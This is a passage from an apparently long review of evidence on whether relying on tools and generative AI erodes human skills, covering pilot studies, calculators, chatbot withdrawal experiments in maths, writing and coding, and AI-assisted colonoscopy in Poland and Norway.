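*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger German study, was less reassuring about hand control. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. Each flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand, in gusty wind and poor visibility, after the autopilot failed. Long-haul pilots, who had made only two to four landings in the previous 30 days, kept less accurately to the correct path than short-haul pilots, who had made about 16. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or years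 since flight school.

Age does not easily explain the difference. The short-haul captains averaged 43 and the long-haul first officers 36, so the less practised group was not always the older one. Aircraft type is a more serious problem, because the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the much heavier A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge this in *Stirring the Pot*, a further analysis of the same pilots, but point out that Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike. Because both groups flew highly automated aircraft, the comparison shows the effect of landing less often, and only indirectly the effect of automation.

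*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, who were probably among the same 126 pilots. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet to keep their licences. The captains were 20 years older on average, so the difference may reflect age as well as practice.

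The disagreement about hand control is smaller than it looks. Casner and colleagues counted a departure from the approach path only when the needle on the display reached the end of its scale, while the German researchers measured every deviation and applied the stricter licensing limit. A modest loss of precision would therefore show up only in the German results. Casner and colleagues also tested volunteers, who may have been more confident than average. Both sets of results are consistent with pilots still being able to fly by hand, but less accurately than before. The German researchers did not test navigation or fault diagnosis, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the more worrying half of Casner and colleagues' findings.

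None of these researchers retrained their pilots and tested them again, so they did not measure how quickly the skills return. But the importance of recent landings suggests that regular practice maintains manual flying skills, and aviation regulators now encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand.

### Calculators in schools

The evidence on calculators is much more favourable. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of schoolchildren, most of which compared mathematics classes that used calculators with classes that did not. They looked at computation (carrying out operations such as long division) and problem solving, which also requires choosing the operation. Among children of average ability, calculator users did better at both in every grade but one. Many of the studies did not allow calculators in the final test, so the gains were partly in unaided performance.

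The exception was fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Pupils of average ability who used calculators did slightly worse at computation than those who did not, although they did better at problem solving. Pupils of high or low ability showed no clear effect. Children that age are still learning written arithmetic, so calculators may have replaced practice they needed. That would be a mild case of never-skilling, but a single grade is too little evidence to be sure.

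Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that pupils improved at both computation and problem solving when they used calculators in lessons and in tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed but showed no overall harm. The meta-analysis grew out of her 2000 doctoral dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, which followed Hembree's method and which Dessart supervised, so it is less independent of Hembree and Dessart's own meta-analysis than it first appears. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, also found the clearest gains in computation when pupils could use calculators in the test, but little sign that they understood the concepts better.

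Calculators did no measurable harm to children who were mostly past the early stages of arithmetic and whose teachers went on teaching them mathematics. The studies compared classes of schoolchildren, so they provide little evidence about adults. A shopkeeper who learned long division at school but has used a calculator for 30 years may well have forgotten how to do it.

### The argument that earlier tools did no lasting harm

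People often cite calculators as a reason not to worry about AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People handed mental work to earlier tools, such as calculators.
2. Those tools did no lasting harm to people's skills, or harmed only skills that people could do without.
3. Generative AI, which produces text, code and other work on request, affects skill in the same way as those tools.
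4. Therefore generative AI will do no lasting harm to skills that people need.

Whether handing mental work to tools did lasting harm depends on the tool. Calculators are the most favourable example for people who argue that it did not, so citing them alone is selective. Writing also supports their argument, although Plato condemned it because he thought it would weaken memory. Cockpit automation is evidence against them, since pilots seem to have lost mental skills that they still need in an emergency. The Navy thought it could do without celestial navigation but changed its mind within a decade.

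Supporters can also point to research on ageing, which involves far more people than the calculator and pilot studies combined. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults with an average age of 69. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment and a 26% lower risk of cognitive decline over time. The association remained after the researchers accounted for wealth, education and health, and it held in the best studies. They were testing the "digital dementia" hypothesis, which predicts the opposite, that a lifetime of using digital technology damages the mind.

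The result is strong evidence against a general mental decline caused by computers and phones, but only indirect evidence about particular skills. The studies recorded dementia diagnoses and scores on general cognitive tests, and a retired navigator could do well on such a test but be unable to use a sextant. The studies also compared people who used technology with people who used it less or not at all, and using a computer may exercise the mind in ways that handing a familiar job to a machine does not. Cause could also run the other way, because people with early dementia may give up devices they find confusing. Benge and Scullin call for more research on the direction of cause.

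Critics of the calculator argument mostly dispute that AI resembles earlier tools. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tools stored information or calculated, but people still had to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can do the composing as well. For example, a pupil who uses a calculator to work out how many 45-seat buses will carry 180 children still has to realise that she should divide 180 by 45. If she types the question into a chatbot and copies the answer, she practises neither the reasoning nor the division.

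Margondai and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis with limited early support. They treat the calculator results as real evidence against it, though they do not mention the fourth-grade exception. They also draw the contrast with earlier tools a little too sharply. A flight management computer keeps track of the flight and moves on to each new step without the pilot having to decide, so it is a closer precedent for AI than a calculator is. Pilots who relied on one made serious mistakes when they had to navigate for themselves. That makes the objection stronger, although the evidence comes from only 16 pilots, with no earlier test results for comparison.

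People who use AI will not necessarily lose the ability to reason or write. A worker who drafts a report herself and then asks AI to criticise it is still composing. The calculator studies suggest that teaching a skill first, and continuing to test it without the tool, can limit the harm. Schools can do this because their purpose is to teach, but a firm that bought AI to save time has less reason to have its staff do the same work by hand.

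## Mathematics and writing: what learners and volunteers can do after AI is withdrawn

Researchers have tested how generative AI affects unaided performance in mathematics and writing by giving people a chatbot and then taking it away. In the main experiments, people had it for between ten minutes and a few hours, so the results are good evidence of how well people do on their next piece of unaided work, but much weaker evidence of how years of use affect a skill.

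### How a withdrawal experiment works

Researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then compare the two groups' scores on similar tasks done without AI. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in ability or motivation, which would also affect their scores. In a large enough experiment, random assignment spreads those differences evenly between the groups, so a gap in scores probably comes from how people practised.

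When people who practised with AI score lower than people who worked alone, they may have learned less rather than lost a skill. Suppose two groups of pupils can each solve 50 of 100 equations. After an hour's practice, the pupils who worked alone can solve 70, and the pupils who had AI can solve 60 without it. The AI group has learned less, but it can still solve ten more equations than before. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, and researchers can tell the two apart only if they also test people at the start.

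Even if scores fell from the first test to the last, the drop might be temporary, because people may be annoyed at losing the tool or, like Bainbridge's operators, need a few minutes to adjust. To find out whether AI permanently erodes an established skill, researchers would need to test people who already have the skill, follow them through long use of AI, and retest them well after it is withdrawn.

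### Fractions and reading after a few minutes with AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three withdrawal experiments with 1,222 paid online participants in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems that got steadily harder. One group had a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the chatbot, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

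Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. To leave out people who could not do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. After this exclusion and an attention check, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group.

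Suppose, for example, that a quarter of each group cannot do fractions at all, and everyone else solves 80% of the test problems whether or not they had AI. If the weak quarter leaves the control group but stays in the AI group, the control group will score 80% and the AI group 60%. The AI will appear to have lowered scores by 20 points even though it had no effect.

Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and corrected it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used only those results and an attention check to decide whom to drop. They dropped 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which vanished before the test, so that both groups lost something from their screens. This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the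 control group 77%. Among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, the AI group solved 78% and the control group 85%.

The second experiment gives the more trustworthy estimate, and its gap is about a third the size of the first experiment's. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and pay did not depend on scores, so some of the six-point gap may come from people who did not try problems they could have solved. Being less willing to persist could be an early sign of trouble, but it is different from forgetting how to add fractions.

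The third experiment used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. The 168 participants worked on five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. This gap is larger than the one for fractions, but its size is less certain because the sample was smaller.

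In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved in the unaided test | Change from the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group (no chatbot) | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

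People chose how to use the chatbot, so the table cannot establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. Those who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both groups practised without AI, so AI cannot have caused that difference. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy problems did not reveal. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated. A fair comparison would randomly assign some people to a chatbot that gives answers and others to one that gives only hints.

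### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly that comparison, made with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The school had placed students in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

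| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the result of Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but no higher on the exam. The tutor's safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but a school that judged it by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much students learned from it.

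An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* concluded that GPT Base harmed students mainly because they used it as a crutch, rather than because its errors misled them. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but students did no clearly worse on exam problems when it tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problems. There was only weak evidence that its arithmetic errors affected their exam results. Liu and colleagues' results support this conclusion, because their chatbot had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards. More accurate AI is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and it could give students more reason to copy.

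The students did not notice the effect. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Surveys that ask people whether AI is weakening their skills could easily miss a real decline.

The students were revising topics they had only recently been taught, and they took each exam at the end of the same session. Bastani and colleagues therefore showed that students can learn less from a lesson when they have an unrestricted chatbot. They did not test whether the students were still behind at the end of the year, or whether a student who had already mastered a topic would lose that mastery.

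### Essays written with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools. Each person did this three times while the researchers recorded their brain's electrical activity. In a fourth session, 18 people from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it.

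Education Week (2025) reports that 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11% in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also showed the weakest connections between brain regions. The researchers reported that these connections did not fully return to normal when the group wrote unaided. They called the effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna*, raise serious objections to the experiment. They calculate that it needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The fourth session, the withdrawal test, had only 18 people, split between two groups. It also reused essay topics from earlier sessions, and familiarity with the topics may have changed how people wrote.

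The brain recordings are even harder to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection when it was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. They ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses and did not explain clearly how they had accounted for chance findings. The paper's results and discussion sections also contradict each other about the fourth session. In the results, people who had switched away from ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had switched to it, but in the discussion they quoted them less accurately.

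Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search-engine group could quote their essays as well as the group with no tools could. They see this as evidence against the idea that cognitive debt grows as people hand over more of the work. It does fit the narrower explanation that people remember what they compose, since search-engine users still composed their own sentences.

The difficulty with quoting is the easiest result to believe, but it is weak evidence of any loss of writing skill. A person who pastes in a paragraph has little reason to remember it, and may still be able to write a good one. Findings about memory and technology also have a mixed record. A famous 2011 study found that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up, but Margondai and colleagues note that parts of this result have repeatedly failed to replicate. Kosmyna's team itself asks journalists,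 in its FAQ for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, not to use words such as "harm" and "damage" or write that AI is making people "dumber".

Other work in this area needs similar caution. Critics of another paper said its results appeared to be mathematically impossible, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026).

### Forgetting how to write Chinese characters

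Chinese handwriting provides a longer record of what happens when a tool takes over part of writing. Many people type Chinese by entering a word's pronunciation and choosing the right character from a list, so they practise recognising characters but not remembering the strokes. Some can then read a character but not write it by hand, which researchers call character amnesia.

*A stroke-level large-scale database of Chinese character handwriting* measures how often people forget how to write different characters. They were more likely to forget characters that were rarer, learned later in life or made up of more strokes. The statistical model starts from a rate of about 6% before adjusting for such features, which indicates the rough scale but is not an average for all characters.

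People forget rare characters most often, as one would expect if disuse were the cause. But they probably also learned those characters less thoroughly, and people presumably forgot some of them before keyboards existed. To estimate how much typing adds to the forgetting, researchers would need to compare people who type a lot with similar people who write by hand, or follow the same people as their habits change.

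The typing method may matter too. *Differential impacts of different keyboard inputting methods on reading and writing skills* concludes that children are better off with methods based on a character's shape than with those based on its sound. A child using a shape-based method still has to recall how the character is built, much as a student using GPT Tutor still has to work out the answer.

For an adult, this loss is far from irreversible in practice. Someone who forgets a character can look it up on a phone and copy it, and a few repetitions may bring it back. Children could lose more, because handwriting and reading are closely linked in Chinese, so a child who writes little by hand may also learn to read less well.

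### Experiments that found little or no harm

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no harm after AI was withdrawn. The researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from a boss about a business problem, using information in an attached report. About half had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Then, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions.

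While it was available, the AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83 among the more educated. After the AI was withdrawn, people who had used it did no worse than the control group. The less educated scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group, and the more educated scored 0.07 higher, though the 0.07 difference could be due to chance.

Two differences in design may explain why these results look better than those of Liu and colleagues. The unaided questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so anyone who had read the chatbot's diagnosis could repeat it. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems. Partly for this reason, Cruces and colleagues say the gains "carry over" and avoid calling them learning. They also paid people up to about $18 depending on how well they did, including on the unaided questions. Liu and colleagues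 paid everyone the same, so their participants had less reason to keep trying when the work became harder.

How people worked with the AI also seemed to matter. Among those who asked it for help with most of the task, people who spent more time than average did much better on the unaided questions, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. People who rushed had submitted equally good emails but could explain much less afterwards. As in Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers and hints, nobody assigned people to work slowly or quickly, so the slower workers may simply have been more conscientious.

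A smaller experiment comes closer to separating learning less from losing a skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 adults on logic puzzles before and after 20 minutes of practice. Each puzzle asked them to put six objects in order using five clues. During practice, one group had no help. The other two could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object, with a small deduction of points for one group and a larger deduction for the other.

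In the final test, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered no help and 87 for those offered expensive help. Every group placed objects correctly faster than in the first test, by 1.95 more objects a minute with no help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. Cheap help may have slowed people's learning, but the evidence that this group improved less is weak, and the group did not end up worse than it started. The help button was also a poor substitute for a chatbot because it could not explain anything.

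Wu and colleagues report that people who used the help button did worse on the final test than people who never did. Participants chose whether to use it, so those who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for help. The time people spent thinking before they asked predicted their improvement, while the number of times they asked did not.

AI can also leave people better at a job. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes research on 5,172 customer-support agents whose firm introduced an AI system that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and they kept some of that gain during outages. Tsipursky suggests that they learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and apply the lesson to the next case. The outages are valuable evidence because they accidentally tested how people do real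 work after AI is withdrawn, but they occurred at a single firm and were not randomly assigned.

Learners can also benefit from AI explanations, at least compared with having none. In a trial with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports mathematics gains of 17% with hints written by ChatGPT and about 2% with no help. Bastani and colleagues gave their control group notes and textbooks. This tougher comparison may partly explain why GPT Tutor showed no benefit.

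### Retests after days or weeks, and the missing evidence on recovery

A gap measured minutes after AI is withdrawn could close or widen by the next day. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which the gap was the same after 48 hours, which suggests that the AI group had learned less to begin with and did not forget faster. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still did worse some time later.

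The largest delayed test had a more encouraging result. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor and took a test a week later. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, students learned slightly more when the tutor talked them through their mistakes and they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That requirement may explain part of the gain, since it makes copying a less useful way to finish.

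School records provide evidence over a longer period. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines an online mathematics programme before and after the release of ChatGPT, using data that cover 3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to *PAUSE* (2026). After the release, students took much less time to finish problems that a chatbot could easily solve, but only when unsupervised. They later did worse on supervised questions about the same material.

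The researchers could not see which students had used AI, so something else that changed over those years might be responsible. But that change would have to affect mainly the problems that chatbots can solve, and mainly unsupervised work, so AI is the most likely explanation. FutureEd points out that these results do not establish how much students use AI or how much harm it does.

Tests after a few days are also too early to detect slow changes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes that future withdrawal tests retest people after 7 to 14 days, but warns that a test after one week cannot establish effects that last for months.

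Researchers have done even less to measure recovery. Liu, Bastani, Cruces, Wu and their colleagues compared the groups' unaided scores, but none then measured how long the AI group needed to catch up by practising alone. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the AI group was six percentage points behind after missing about ten minutes of unaided practice. That loss hardly matters if another ten minutes would have closed the gap, but if people who had relied on AI for a year needed several weeks to catch up, a school or employer would have to plan for that delay before it could manage without the AI.

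## Coding and colonoscopy: what working professionals can do after AI is withdrawn

Experienced professionals learned their jobs before AI arrived, so they have established skills to lose. In experiments and observational studies of software developers who lost access to AI, researchers mostly measured how much the developers learned or produced. Colonoscopy researchers have come closer to measuring skill loss, because they compared the same doctors' unaided performance before and after a period of using AI.

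### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least once a week for more than a year, but none was familiar with Trio. Trio is a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Both groups knew that a quiz would follow, and they took it without AI.

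The AI group scored 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI scored 67%. The gap, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which helps explain why it saved so little time. People without AI made more mistakes, including some about the concepts in the quiz, and may have learned from fixing them.

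Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
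| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people chose their own approach. Those who relied on AI to fix errors took the longest and scored the lowest, which suggests they were already struggling. The highest score comes from a group of only two people.

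AI does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, though they too had chosen how to use it.

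Shen and Tamkin's trial measured learning, not skill loss, because none of the engineers knew Trio beforehand. It did not test whether they got worse at the ordinary Python they already knew. The result is closer to never-skilling, on a very small scale. It could still matter to experienced developers, who have to learn new libraries throughout their careers. A developer who always let AI handle the unfamiliar parts could keep her old skills and still become less able to work unaided as software changed.

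### Developers who did not want to work without AI

To find out whether developers lose established skills, researchers need experienced developers who are willing to work without AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has found such developers increasingly hard to recruit (METR, 2026). In August 2025 it began an experiment that eventually included 57 experienced open-source developers. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

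Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main reason was that developers now expect AI to save them more time.

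These refusals are weak evidence that anyone has lost a skill. A developer who won't spend 20 hours on a job that takes two with AI may still be able to do it unaided. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests that the developer finds it slow but can still do it.

The refusals make skill loss harder to detect. If the people who rely on AI most are the least willing to work without it, a withdrawal test with volunteers will miss those who have had the least practice working unaided. Although METR says the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, those are the ones that matter most for measuring skill loss.

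METR's results also cannot separate the effect of better tools from that of weaker unaided performance. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. When ten of the same developers took part again later, they took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers a real speed-up likely, and the tools had certainly improved. But METR compared work with and without AI, so developers who had become slower without AI would also have seemed to benefit more from it. To rule this out, researchers would need to give developers tasks of similar difficulty at both times.

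### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban takes AI away even from people who would not volunteer to give it up. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who shared code on GitHub. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it began, and compared the change in Italy with the change in the other countries. Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, would cancel out.

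The ban had no clear effect on Italian users' output as a whole. Less experienced users became slightly more productive. About 23% of them produced something on an average day, and the ban raised that share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and requests for new features), though the evidence for that decline is weak. Kreitmeir and Raschky had to judge experience by the age of a user's GitHub account, which is a rough guide.

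ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down by giving them answers they couldn't recognise as wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test from that period in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also consider whether it was simply a distraction.

The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that software releases by Italian developers fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. It found no consistent change in the same developers' total activity, so the fall is weaker evidence of dependence than a drop in overall output would be. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that version with the larger analysis, which gives a very different impression, so the 50% figure is a poor basis for any claim about lost skill.

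Even the newer analysis provides little evidence about deskilling. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy banned it, so few people had relied on it long enough to forget much. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available, and Google searches for ways around the ban rose sharply. Coding tools have also improved so much since 2023 that a similar ban today could have very different effects.

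### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI detection systems highlight possible growths on the video as the doctor works.

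Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

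Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The decline was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and detection fell at all four centres. If adenomas were equally common in both groups of patients, about six more people in every 100 went home not knowing they had one.

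The decline is surprisingly fast for a skill fading through disuse. The doctors had decades of experience, and in the second period they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Research on skill decay suggests that thorough learning and regular practice both slow the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI prompts may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without them. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far while AI was marking the video. If doctors kept that habit when working without AI, they could miss growths they could still recognise. A reminder to search the whole screen might fix that quickly, whereas a doctor who could no longer recognise a flat growth would need retraining. The detection rate would fall in either case, so it cannot show which problem the doctors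 had.

### Other explanations for the Polish result

The number of colonoscopies in the analysis also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the heavier workload might explain the result.

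Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera. Busy doctors may rush this step, and those who do are likely to miss more. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, a gap that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. Hurry could explain much of the decline if doctors had spent less time looking, but a loss of skill or attention would be more likely if they had spent the same time and found less.

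The patients had changed too. In the second period 45% were men, up from 38%, and the median age was 59, down from 62. Men tend to have more adenomas and younger people fewer, so these changes would have opposite effects on how many adenomas were found. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for both. They could not fully adjust for why patients needed a colonoscopy, because the reason was missing from the records for more than a third of them.

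Results from the days with AI also suggest that something other than unaided skill had changed. With AI on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. If they had become worse only at working unaided, their detection rate with AI should have stayed at or above its old level. Harder cases, a heavier workload, or a general loss of attention that the AI only partly made up for would lower detection both with and without AI.

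Among other critics, Margondai and colleagues note that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first objection is weak because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, which is similar to the proportional drop in the detection rate but less certain. Advanced adenomas, which are usually larger and more dangerous, stayed level at about six per 100 colonoscopies. They are too rare for the comparison to rule out a modest decline, but the result suggests that the doctors were mostly missing smaller growths.

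Part of the decline may also have been regression to the mean, a return to normal after an unusually good three months. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, from 39.7% to 27.6%, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this effect could explain it.

A comparison group would have helped with most of these problems. If detection had also fallen at similar Polish centres that never introduced AI, the suspension of screening would be the more likely cause. Without such a group, the result justifies further investigation but falls well short of proving that AI weakened the doctors' skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about the paper.

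In one of those letters, which has the same title as the original paper, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors changed but dispute that the change was necessarily bad. They argue that doctors with a reliable detection system may practise spotting growths less and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They think this "skill reallocation" is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. However, the Polish results show little sign of a benefit from such a shift, since detection with AI was no higher than before AI was introduced.

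### A Norwegian test after AI was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested doctors after taking AI away altogether. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

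| Colonoscopies in which a polyp of at least 5 mm was found | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in polyp detection among either experienced or less experienced doctors once AI was withdrawn. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate was still higher afterwards than at the start, but that difference almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed throughout the study.

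For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the six doctors found polyps less often after AI than before it and three found them more often, but most of those changes could easily be due to chance.

The Norwegian results neither support nor refute the Polish ones, because the researchers measured different things at different times. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on days without AI, while they still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors only after AI was withdrawn, and suggest that any deskilling may disappear after that point. This is plausible if the problem is inattention. But they did not test the doctors without AI during the period when it was in use, so they do not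 know whether there was any loss to recover from.

The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, the same decline in Norway could have gone unnoticed. Small growths are less dangerous, so a decline limited to them would matter less to patients.

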